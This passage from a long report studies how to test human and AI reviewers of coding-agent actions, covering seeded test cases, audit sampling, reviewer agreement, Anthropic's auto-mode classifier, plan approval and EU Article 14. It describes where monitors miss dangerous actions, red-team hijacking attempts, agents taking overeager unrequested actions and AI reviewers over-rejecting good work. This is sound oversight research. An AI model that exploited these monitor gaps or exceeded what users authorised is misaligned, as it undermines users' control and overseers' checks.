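| 50% | 60 | 2 h | 13% | 5.1 |

The last column uses Turan's assumed fatigue curve with a capacity of 50 cases, and spreads the dangerous cases evenly among the escalated ones. On that curve, the extra cases do more harm by tiring reviewers than by taking up their time. Mammogram readers showed much less decline, so the real harm from fatigue may be small. The organisation can avoid it by having reviewers read the ordinary cases last, but reviewers would then know that these cases were almost certainly harmless and might skim them.

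Ordinary cases will do little to correct a reviewer's sense of how common danger is. Even when they make up half the queue, 13% of the queue's cases are dangerous, compared with 2% of everything the agent does. Ordinary cases also give reviewers few dangers to learn from. A reviewer who sees 15 ordinary cases a day would come across a dangerous one about every 12 or 13 working days, and might not recognise it.

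Their main use is to teach reviewers what the agent's work normally looks like. For that, 15 consecutive actions from one session should be better than 15 scattered ones, because they show the agent's habits.

### Practice on simulated cases

Simulated cases can give reviewers practice with dangerous cases, which are rare in ordinary work, and the quick feedback that ordinary work lacks. Suppose a reviewer spends 100 minutes a month on 20 simulated cases, ten of them dangerous, and reads an explanation after each answer. Reading 15 ordinary cases a day would take ten hours a month and include only one or two dangerous cases, and nobody would point them out.

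In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, similar bursts of practice reduced misses but increased false alarms. The practice cases should therefore include harmless requests that look alarming, and the organisation should count unnecessary refusals as well as misses in the days after a session.

Casner and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to choose practice cases. The pilots had difficulty spotting failed instruments, but this would probably have gone unnoticed in normal flight because the warning system would have alerted them to the failures. A review team could remove the risk label and the agent's explanation from some practice cases, see which dangers reviewers still recognise, and focus further practice on the ones they miss.

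Past incidents and near misses make good simulations because they are realistic and someone has already worked out the right answer. But as Bainbridge pointed out about plant operators, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. To catch one, reviewers have to know the work well enough to notice that something is odd, which is a reason to keep some unassisted work even where the simulations are good.

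## How to test reviewers and find the cases the filter missed

To find out whether review works, an organisation has to put cases with known answers into the queue and check some of the cases that never reached it. Training reviewers doesn't show whether they catch dangerous actions. Most review software records how often reviewers approve, how long they take and how many cases are waiting, but a reviewer can do well on all of these while making bad decisions.

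### What routine figures can show

In the running example, a perfect reviewer of the strict queue refuses the 15 dangerous actions and approves the other 45, so their approval rate is 75%. Someone who refuses 15 cases at random has the same approval rate but catches only about four of the dangerous actions.

An approval rate can still give the minimum number of dangerous actions a reviewer missed, because a reviewer can't catch more dangerous actions than they refuse. If 15 of the 60 strict cases are dangerous, a reviewer who approves 58 has caught at most two and missed at least 13. This works only when a large share of the cases in the queue are dangerous.

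Very short review times also reveal approvals made without reading the case, since nobody can check a 200-line script in two seconds. A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the case, because they may have been away from their desk. Average times are harder to interpret, since the English mammogram readers sped up with no clear loss of accuracy. A count of approvals that were too quick for anyone to have read the case is more useful than an average.

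A short queue may mean that reviewers are keeping up or that they are deciding cases without reading them carefully. Its average length does show how long people wait for an answer, since dividing it by the arrival rate gives the average wait. The strict filter sends 7.5 cases an hour, so if three are waiting on average, the average wait is about 24 minutes. A developer whose agent sits idle that long has a good reason to look for a way around the review.

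### Test images in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded cases for more than 20 years. Their system, threat image projection (TIP), adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. Staff search the bag unless it was a test, in which case the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Airports use TIP to measure how well screeners detect threats and to show screeners threats more often, since people tend to miss rare targets.

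The largest study of whether the scores mean anything is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The researchers first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners and not luck in which images they got. If $n_1$ images give a reliability of $R_1$, the number needed for a reliability of $R_2$ is

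$$n_2 = n_1 \times \frac{R_2/(1-R_2)}{R_1/(1-R_1)}.$$

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is to reach at least 0.8, which took 159 images.

By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, more than most screeners had seen. The average score had risen to around 90%, so the test no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, but it was impossible to tell which from the data.

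Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP score raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean that someone finds 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing people, or for following a team over time, than for estimating how many threats get through. The study didn't examine whether the test images make screeners better at finding real threats.

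A testing programme can also fail for administrative reasons. *Aviation Security* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of American airports had sent no TIP results to the national database in fiscal year 2013. The Transportation Security Administration had turned TIP off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and staff had to upload results from some older machines by hand.

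The agency's covert tests had a worse problem. Local staff normally ran them, but when a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse, which suggests that the earlier scores were too high. The first findings suggested that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results later narrowed, after headquarters discussed the results with local managers. An organisation that reviews AI actions could easily repeat this mistake by letting a team's own manager write and schedule its tests.

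### Making seeded cases for an agent's queue

A seeded case is useful only if reviewers can't tell it from a real one. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 TIP images to 83 screeners. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, and screeners found these threats more easily. Excluding these images would have raised the airport's overall miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to about 12.8%.

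Simple, uncluttered bags had a much larger effect. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of these bags, which a smuggler would presumably avoid, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points.

Seeded requests can be too easy to judge in two ways. Some look out of place, such as a command to wipe a customer database in the middle of a session about documentation. Others fit the session but are too simple, such as a one-line deletion, which is much easier to judge than a real danger hidden in a long script. One way to avoid both problems is to copy a real case, change a single fact, such as the database that a deletion would affect, and then update the record counts, the history and the agent's explanation to match. Some seeded cases should be dangerous only because of an earlier step, since reviewers have particular trouble with those.

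The organisation should also keep changing the collection. American airport officials replace test images that nearly everyone catches and check whether images that most people miss are unrealistically hard. Reviewers may catch an image or request that has circulated for a year only because they remember it.

Harmless seeded cases are just as necessary as harmful ones. The TIP system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only whether screeners found the test threats, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. Safe requests that look alarming, like those suggested for practice sessions, show whether reviewers catch more because their judgement has improved or because they refuse more requests of every kind.

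#### Keeping them from acting

Replacing only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's planted-command study, is risky in live work. The false text hides a real request, so the reviewer's answer could release an action they never saw. The software should discard that answer and then show the real request, as airport screeners look at the bag a second time.

For a central review team, creating a separate case with no agent behind it is safer. The case should contain nothing that can run, and the software that carries out approved actions should check each case against a hidden list of tests, so that an accident would take two failures. Someone on duty also needs access to the list, in case a reviewer responds to a test by locking an account or phoning a customer. The organisation should keep test cases out of its incident counts and the data it uses to retrain the filter.

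#### How often, and whether to tell staff

A reviewer of the strict queue who gets three dangerous seeded cases a day will need 34 working days to reach 100. A team of five will together reach 100 in seven days. This is a reason to measure the team often and individuals only occasionally.

More frequent tests give faster results, but they also change how often reviewers see dangerous actions. Three tests a day make little difference in the strict queue, which already contains 15 dangerous actions a day. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, an automated reviewer refused only seven of 720 requests. Adding dangerous tests at the airport's rate of about 3% would mean 22 tests, or about three for every real danger. This would probably make reviewers more alert, which is welcome, but their catch rate would then measure how they perform when the queue contains tests. If the organisation tested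 them for only one month a year, the result might be a poor guide to their performance in the other eleven.

The airport's screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which images were tests. The same arrangement seems right for reviewers. They will notice the tests sooner or later, and a team that discovers secret tests may put its effort into spotting them. Even an open programme can cause friction. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017) describes an Italian airport where a change to TIP had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance. Reviewers should know roughly how often tests appear and what managers will do with the results.

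Reviewers should also learn the right answer straight after each test. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no test image. A reviewer who refuses a request and sees no test notice might similarly conclude that they were wrong to worry, so the refusal should stand until someone has investigated.

### What a score of 15 out of 20 means

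Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 dangerous seeded cases. Their estimated catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. A reviewer with a true rate of 51% would catch 15 or more only about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 91% would catch 15 or fewer about as rarely.

| Dangerous seeded cases | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 51% to 91% |
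| 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% |
| 200 | 150 | 68% to 81% |
| 400 | 300 | 70% to 79% |

The interval shrinks slowly, because halving its width takes about four times as many cases. Twenty cases are enough to identify a very poor reviewer, such as one who catches only three, but too few to rank staff fairly or choose a threshold. On the earlier figures, the broad filter is safer than the strict one only if its reviewers catch more than about 78% of the dangerous actions, and a reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 could have a true catch rate above or below that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 90%, the organisation would need about 200 dangerous seeded cases in each queue.

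These intervals account only for chance. If the seeded cases are easier than real ones, even a test with 400 of them won't show how well reviewers handle real cases, however narrow the interval is.

### Why the queue can't reveal filter misses

Even if reviewers pass every test, dangerous actions could still get through because the filter never escalated them. Reviewers' answers on escalated cases don't help find these missed actions. If reviewers correctly refuse 15 of the 60 strict cases, the organisation knows that the filter's precision is 25%, but the filter could have missed five dangerous actions or 50 and still produced the same queue.

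*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to illustrate the general difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore unrepresentative, and a prediction program that does well on them might do badly on the rest. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that people want to improve.

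Selective escalation has this problem twice over, since nobody examines the allowed actions and the refused ones never run.

Retraining the filter on reviewers' answers can make its blind spots permanent. If the filter never escalates uploads to file-sharing sites, reviewers never refuse one, and the new filter has no examples showing that some of them are dangerous. Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of cases, but this can't make up for a kind that is missing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on such data, even when the records include everything that influenced the original decisions.

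Incident reports help find some of the missed cases. For each report, the organisation can check whether the filter escalated the action, and so whether the filter or the reviewer missed it. But reports cover only harm that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often the filter misses harmful actions.

### Auditing the actions that ran

Estimating filter misses from a random audit sample takes more cases than most people would guess. The strict filter leaves five dangerous actions among 940, a rate of about 0.5%. If the rate is $p$, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ is

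$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous action, $n$ has to be about 560. An auditor who reads 28 cases a day, at two minutes each, would spend nearly an hour a day for 20 working days and would expect to find about three dangerous actions. A better filter is harder to check because the auditor has to read more cases. The broad filter misses only one action in 600, so the same 95% chance would take about 1,800 cases.

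An audit that finds no dangerous cases still puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the audit covered $n$ cases, the true rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). With 300 cases, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or about nine filter misses a day.

#### Sampling more near the threshold

If the filter's scores are reasonably accurate, most of its misses should fall just below the threshold. Suppose 140 of the 940 actions score close to the threshold, and these include four of the five dangerous ones. The auditor could read 14 cases a day from this group and 14 from the rest.

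| | Just below the threshold | Well below it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 140 | 800 |
| Dangerous actions per day | 4 | 1 |
| Cases audited per day | 14 | 14 |
| Actions that each audited case represents | 10 | 57 |

Over 20 days, the auditor would expect to find about eight dangerous actions instead of three. Checking about 200 cases would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The auditor can't simply add up the results, because the sample contains far too many cases from near the threshold. Each dangerous action has to count for the number of actions that its case represents. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ actions, of which the auditor reads $n_h$ and finds $d_h$ dangerous, the estimated number of filter misses is

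$$\hat{D} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,d_h.$$

Suppose the auditor finds eight dangerous actions near the threshold and one far below it. The estimate is 8 × 10 + 1 × 57, or 137 misses in 20 days, about seven a day. Without the weights, nine dangerous cases in 560 would give an estimate of 15 a day. The true number in this example is five a day, and the weighted estimate is too high because one chance find far below the threshold counted for 57.

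Because of that sensitivity, the auditor shouldn't spend all their time near the threshold. The overall estimate is most precise when each group is sampled in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers within it, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here it would put about 45% of the sample near the threshold, so an even split is close to ideal. A purely random audit would need about 975 cases to match the precision of this one, which uses 560. Sampling far below the threshold is also the only way to find mistakes the filter made with high confidence.

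The organisation won't know the rates in advance, so it can start with a small audit and use the result to plan a larger one. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) does this with labels that an AI model gave to LinkedIn records. In a first audit of 350 records, the model had missed 62 and wrongly flagged eight, so the paper's rule directs the next audit to the unflagged records. With a modified labelling method, the first audit found 28 misses and 12 wrong flags. This left it unclear which kind of error mattered more, so the rule divides the second audit between flagged and unflagged records.

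#### What auditors miss

Dangerous actions are even rarer in the cases auditors check than in those most reviewers see. If auditors overlook 30% of them, as people did in the laboratory when targets were very rare, they would need about 800 cases, not 560, for a 95% chance of recognising one. They would also underestimate the miss rate. Adding seeded cases to the audit sample too would show what share the auditors catch, and dividing the estimate by that share would correct it. Auditors do have some advantages over reviewers, since no agent is waiting for them and they can look at what the action did.

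An auditor who reads single actions from different sessions will probably miss harm spread over several actions, like the ten small database exports described earlier. Part of the audit should therefore cover whole sessions chosen at random, although 50 actions from one session give a less precise estimate of the overall miss rate than 50 from different sessions.

Random audits can estimate how many cases the filter missed with fairly few checks, but preventing misses this way takes a great many. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) compares its methods with random auditing, which would have to check 95% of an AI's decisions to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%.

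### When reviewers disagree about the answer

Both seeded cases and audits need someone to decide which actions are dangerous. In Turan's test with AI personas on 125 actions, overall agreement was a kappa of 0.52. The "cautious" and "compliance" personas agreed fairly well (0.71), while the "pragmatic" one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). They differed mostly in how much risk they would tolerate. If all 125 actions had been in a review queue, its precision would have been 64% by the cautious persona's standard and 30% by the pragmatic one's. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did, and Turan proposes measuring this.

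An organisation can measure how much its reviewers agree through double review, in which two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. Doing this for 10% of the strict queue adds six reviews a day, or 12 minutes of work.

The percentage of matching answers can make agreement look better than it is. Jarmak gives an example with 100 cases, in which two graders both pass 85, both fail 5 and split on the other 10. They agree on 90%, but since each passes 90 of the cases, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

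$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.44,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, and their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A pair of rubber-stampers can therefore look like a well-trained team until someone checks whether they ever refuse anything.

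When the two reviewers disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, should decide the case. The adjudicator should see both reviewers' reasons but not their names, so that seniority doesn't influence the decision. The adjudicator's most useful job is to record why the reviewers disagreed. One of them may have overlooked a fact, which calls for feedback. Both may have lacked a fact, which calls for a better display. Or they may have understood the case equally well and differed over how much risk is acceptable. More training won't resolve a disagreement about risk, so whoever is responsible for the risk has to choose a rule and write it down.

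Two reviewers can agree on a wrong answer because they trust the same misleading summary. That is one reason to have specialists set the answers to seeded cases independently, using the full record. Cases on which the specialists disagree are unsuitable for scoring reviewers but good for discussion. Leaving these cases out makes the test easier than the real queue, which is another reason to expect reviewers to do worse on real cases than on seeded ones.

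### Warning signs

The same change in a figure can have a harmless cause or a serious one. The tests below can usually distinguish between the two if the organisation has enough cases.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Test that tells the explanations apart |
|---|---|---|
| The approval rate rises. | The agent's requests have become safer, or reviewers have stopped reading them. | Compare catch rates on seeded cases before and after the rise. Have a specialist judge a random sample of approvals again. |
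| Many approvals take only a few seconds. | The cases are routine and easy to recognise, or reviewers approve anything that looks routine. | Seed dangerous cases that look routine at first glance. |
| The queue stays short although more cases arrive. | Reviewers have better tools, or they are rushing. | Compare catch rates on seeded cases at busy and quiet times, assigning the cases at random. |
| The catch rate on seeded cases falls. | Reviewers are tired, lack context or have lost skill. | Give them similar cases when they are rested, then with the full history. If they still miss the danger, skill is the likely problem. |
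| The catch rate on seeded cases keeps rising. | Reviewers are improving, or they recognise the tests. | Compare results on old cases with results on new ones written by an outsider. |
| Reviewers catch most seeded cases, but incidents continue. | The seeded cases are too easy, or the filter is missing the dangerous actions. | Check whether the filter escalated the action behind each incident. |
| Reviewers refuse more requests. | The agent has become more dangerous, or reviewers have become stricter. | Seed harmless cases, and repeat a fixed set of borderline ones. |
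| An audit finds no filter misses. | The filter works well, the sample was too small, or the auditors overlooked something. | Work out the highest miss rate that fits the sample, and put seeded cases into the next audit. |
| Two reviewers almost always agree. | The standard is clear, or both approve nearly everything. | Calculate kappa, and check how many dangerous seeded cases each of them refused. |

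## When to use a human reviewer, an automated reviewer or a fixed approval step

If tests show that reviewers miss too much, an organisation may need to change who reviews what. It can have a person approve every action of a certain kind, such as every change to a live database, however safe it looks. It can send a person only the escalated cases, as in the running example. It can let an AI reviewer decide and call a person only when the agent gets stuck. Or it can have a person approve the agent's plan or finished work instead of the individual steps.

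| Arrangement | What it asks of human attention | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action of one kind | One decision per action, mostly on harmless requests, which encourages habitual approval | Dangerous actions of other kinds, actions the rule fails to recognise, and dangerous requests that people approve |
| A person sees only escalated cases | Fewer decisions, but each arrives without the surrounding work | Filter misses and reviewer misses |
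| An AI reviewer decides and a person is the fallback | Very little, at unpredictable moments | Dangerous actions the AI allows, which no person sees, and harmless ones it blocks |
| A person approves a plan or a finished result | A few long decisions per task | Dangerous steps the plan doesn't mention, and harm done before the result is ready |

A fixed approval step is the simplest of the three options. No model has to judge the risk, so a filter that wrongly rates a case as safe can't keep it from a person. But the rule has to recognise the action, and one that looks for database deletion commands will miss a Python script that deletes the same records. The step also works only for rare actions. Reviewing ten live-database changes a day takes 20 minutes at two minutes each, but requiring approval for every shell command produces so many prompts that developers click through them.

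### Escalating the cases an agent doubts

The size of an escalation queue depends partly on how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. Each audit was a question about a patient's record, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence percentage, and any verdict with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

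Let $k$ be the share of verdicts that the organisation accepts without review, $a$ the share of those that are right, and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = k\,a + (1-k)\,h.$$

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases. They then used the other half to check, with 95% confidence, that reliability was at least 76%.

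Working alone on the first half, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time. To meet the same reliability target, clinicians had to review 29.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4, about a third more. The published figures imply that about 84% of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% of those from GPT-5.4.

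No clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would get 90% of escalated cases right ($h = 0.9$) for every agent, although they acknowledge that these cases may be unusually hard. If clinicians got only 70% right, estimated reliability would be about 80% with Sonnet 5 and 75% with GPT-5.4. By the stricter statistical test, Sonnet 5 needs clinicians to be right at least 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 needs 80.5%.

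The amount of review needed at a single target is also a noisy way to compare agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only usable threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician. With only 10.9% of cases reviewed, GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2%, which was too close to the target to pass the test. An organisation planning its staffing would need to compare agents at several targets, using its own reviewers' measured accuracy instead of the 0.9.

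### How Anthropic's automated reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules approve some actions before they reach the AI reviewer. They allow file reads, as well as edits to files inside the project, which developers can check later through version control. The software also applies the user's narrow permission rules, but not broad ones such as permission to run any Python script.

A classifier, itself a language model, judges the remaining actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same information and can clear it. The classifier's instructions include more than twenty default rules, covering actions such as mass deletion and sending internal data outside the organisation. They also require it to check what the user authorised. A request to "clean up my branches",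 for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It removed the tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent did more than the user wanted. But without them, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

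A blocked agent can ask the user directly. If it doesn't, control returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no user interface, the software ends the process at either limit.

Random errors would rarely trigger this fallback. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if its errors were independent, the chance of it blocking any three consecutive harmless actions would be about 1 in 16 million. Twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. The fallback therefore usually means that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake. The user may not have been watching, so they need to see the earlier attempts and the reasons for the blocks to tell which it is.

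### What the results can support

In the planted-command study, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, while the human testers refused 13.6%. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer.

A second check by these testers would have added little, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they tended to miss the same commands as the automated reviewer. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. If human and automated mistakes had been unrelated, they would have refused about 16. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they were badly placed to notice anything the automated reviewer had missed.

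Clearly dangerous commands are also an easier test than real mistakes. The classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which didn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. The user would have known what they meant, so there is a reason to ask users in such cases even if they are poor at spotting dangerous commands.

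Two outside groups also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across attacks Anthropic had seen and others it hadn't. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. The Trajectory Labs result shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even when the agents ran without permission checks.

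A model graded real user sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review. It assessed how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among these flagged sessions, 2.4% of those under automated review and 6.3% of those under manual approval contained serious, unrequested harm at the level of deleting rows from a live database.

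These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them involving serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same rate of harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

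Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in skill or type of work. In manual mode, a user's broad permission rules stay in force, so some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. If so, removing the rules could have prevented that harm without an AI reviewer.

Anthropic sells the product and designed most of these comparisons, so independent replication would be valuable. But the gap in the planted-command study is too large to dismiss, and given these results it is hard to argue that manually approving every command is the safer default for ordinary users. The results don't show that the classifier is better than a careful expert, or how much harm another organisation would avoid by adopting it.

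Anthropic says its auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made the mode the default, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### AI reviewers can raise false alarms too

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can reject a lot of good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as reviewers on 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. Half of the recommendations were correct and half broke one criterion. The customer reviews shown always included the one that exposed the error. The researchers varied how much the assistant claimed to have done, from no account of its work to a detailed trace that listed each check.

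Giving the models a detailed trace raised the share of correct recommendations they wrongly rejected from 39% to 60%. They caught nearly every error with or without the trace.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let $H$ be the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer rejects, $F$ the share of good ones it rejects, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

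$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big).$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the reviewer tells good from bad, and a lower $c$ means the reviewer rejects more readily. As the trace went from absent to detailed, $d'$ changed little (2.42 to 2.66), while $c$ fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

The increase came mostly from three models with publicly available weights. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations when given no trace and 96% when given the most elaborate one. For two Claude Opus models, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen was also almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so filtering out its less confident rejections wouldn't have helped.

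The stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason and cut Qwen's false alarm rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. Designers can easily apply this to agents by stating which file, account or database each piece of evidence concerns. Chen and colleagues also suggest removing or summarising the worker's trace before it reaches a reviewer that is easily affected by it, much as Anthropic's classifier does for a different reason.

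The extra suspicion causes more false alarms for each miss it prevents when danger is rare. In the experiment, where half the recommendations were wrong, the detailed trace was worth including only if a miss was at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. At the running example's prevalence of 2%, the same error rates would produce about 206 more false alarms a day and prevent 0.28 misses, so a miss would have to be about 735 times as harmful.

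If these false alarms went to a person, a rate of 39% would produce about 382 harmless cases a day, almost exactly as many as the broad filter does, and recreate the problem the AI reviewer was meant to solve. At Anthropic's reported rate of 0.4%, there would be about four. The tasks were very different, and results on 19 restaurant problems can't predict how a model will judge database commands. But the two rates differ so much that an organisation shouldn't assume its AI reviewer will have a low one.

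Someone also has to check the AI reviewer. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), warns that as developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. Audit samples and seeded cases work for checking both AI and human reviewers.

### Approving plans and finished work

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single requests, which may mean that they pay more attention to larger, rarer decisions. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, and the user can compare it with what they wanted, while a command arrives in the middle of something else and may be hard to understand.

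But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that a plan bundles $n$ separate choices and that a user objects to each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. The chance that they reject the plan is

$$1 - 0.97^n,$$

which reaches 39% when $n$ is about 16. A plan with 16 choices in it would therefore have the observed rejection rate even if people gave each choice no more thought than they give a command. To settle the question, researchers could plant the same dangerous step in some plans and in some single requests, and compare how often people notice it.

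Another limit of plan approval is that many errors arise later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The typical error began early, 18% of the way through the run, but only 37 began while an agent was setting the task's scope or choosing what to do. Another 34 began while an agent was carrying out an action. Approving the initial plan could have prevented at most those 37 errors, and probably fewer, because agents also revise their plans as they go.

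In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these no agent acted on it. This supports checking a run partway through, or reviewing the finished result against the record. The study covered only failed runs, many of them attempts to answer research questions, so it doesn't show how often such checks would catch a dangerous command.

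Reviewing finished work lets the person see what the agent actually produced. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, for example, let agents work in auto mode and give engineers the completed code changes to review. This is reasonable for code, because a bad change does little harm until someone merges it, but it doesn't help when an agent has already emailed a customer list to the wrong address.

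### What Article 14 requires

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems but leaves the choice of arrangement largely open. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text of that part of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely.

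Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about incidents involving agents were no more careful, and in Levari and colleagues' experiments, warnings didn't stop people's standards from shifting. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. Results from seeded cases would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a record that reviewers had attended a course on automation bias.

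The article requires a fixed approval step in one situation, when a remote biometric system identifies someone. The organisation using the system can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can do damage, so many of the queues described here may still fall outside Article 14 after those dates.

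### Choosing an arrangement

Different actions by the same agent can need different arrangements, so the organisation should group the agent's actions by type and apply these steps to each type.

1. Ask whether someone could undo the action before it does harm. If so, let the agent proceed and have a person review the finished result. Edits under version control qualify, but sending data outside the organisation doesn't. A backup counts only if someone has tested restoring it.

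2. If the action is irreversible, ask whether anyone would ever approve it in normal work. If not, block it with a fixed rule. Auto mode does this for sending secrets to outside services, which a user can do only by leaving the mode or running the command themselves.

3. If a mistake would be very costly, count how many such actions there are. When a qualified person can read them all without hurrying, require approval for each one and show the full history. When there are too many, reserve this step for the costliest and find a way for the agent to do the rest reversibly, such as by working on a copy.

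4. For the remaining actions, test human and AI reviewers on the same seeded cases, both dangerous and harmless. Choose the arrangement with the lowest total cost of misses, false alarms and reviewing time. Record which cases each reviewer misses, because a second reviewer is worth adding only if they catch what the first one lets through.

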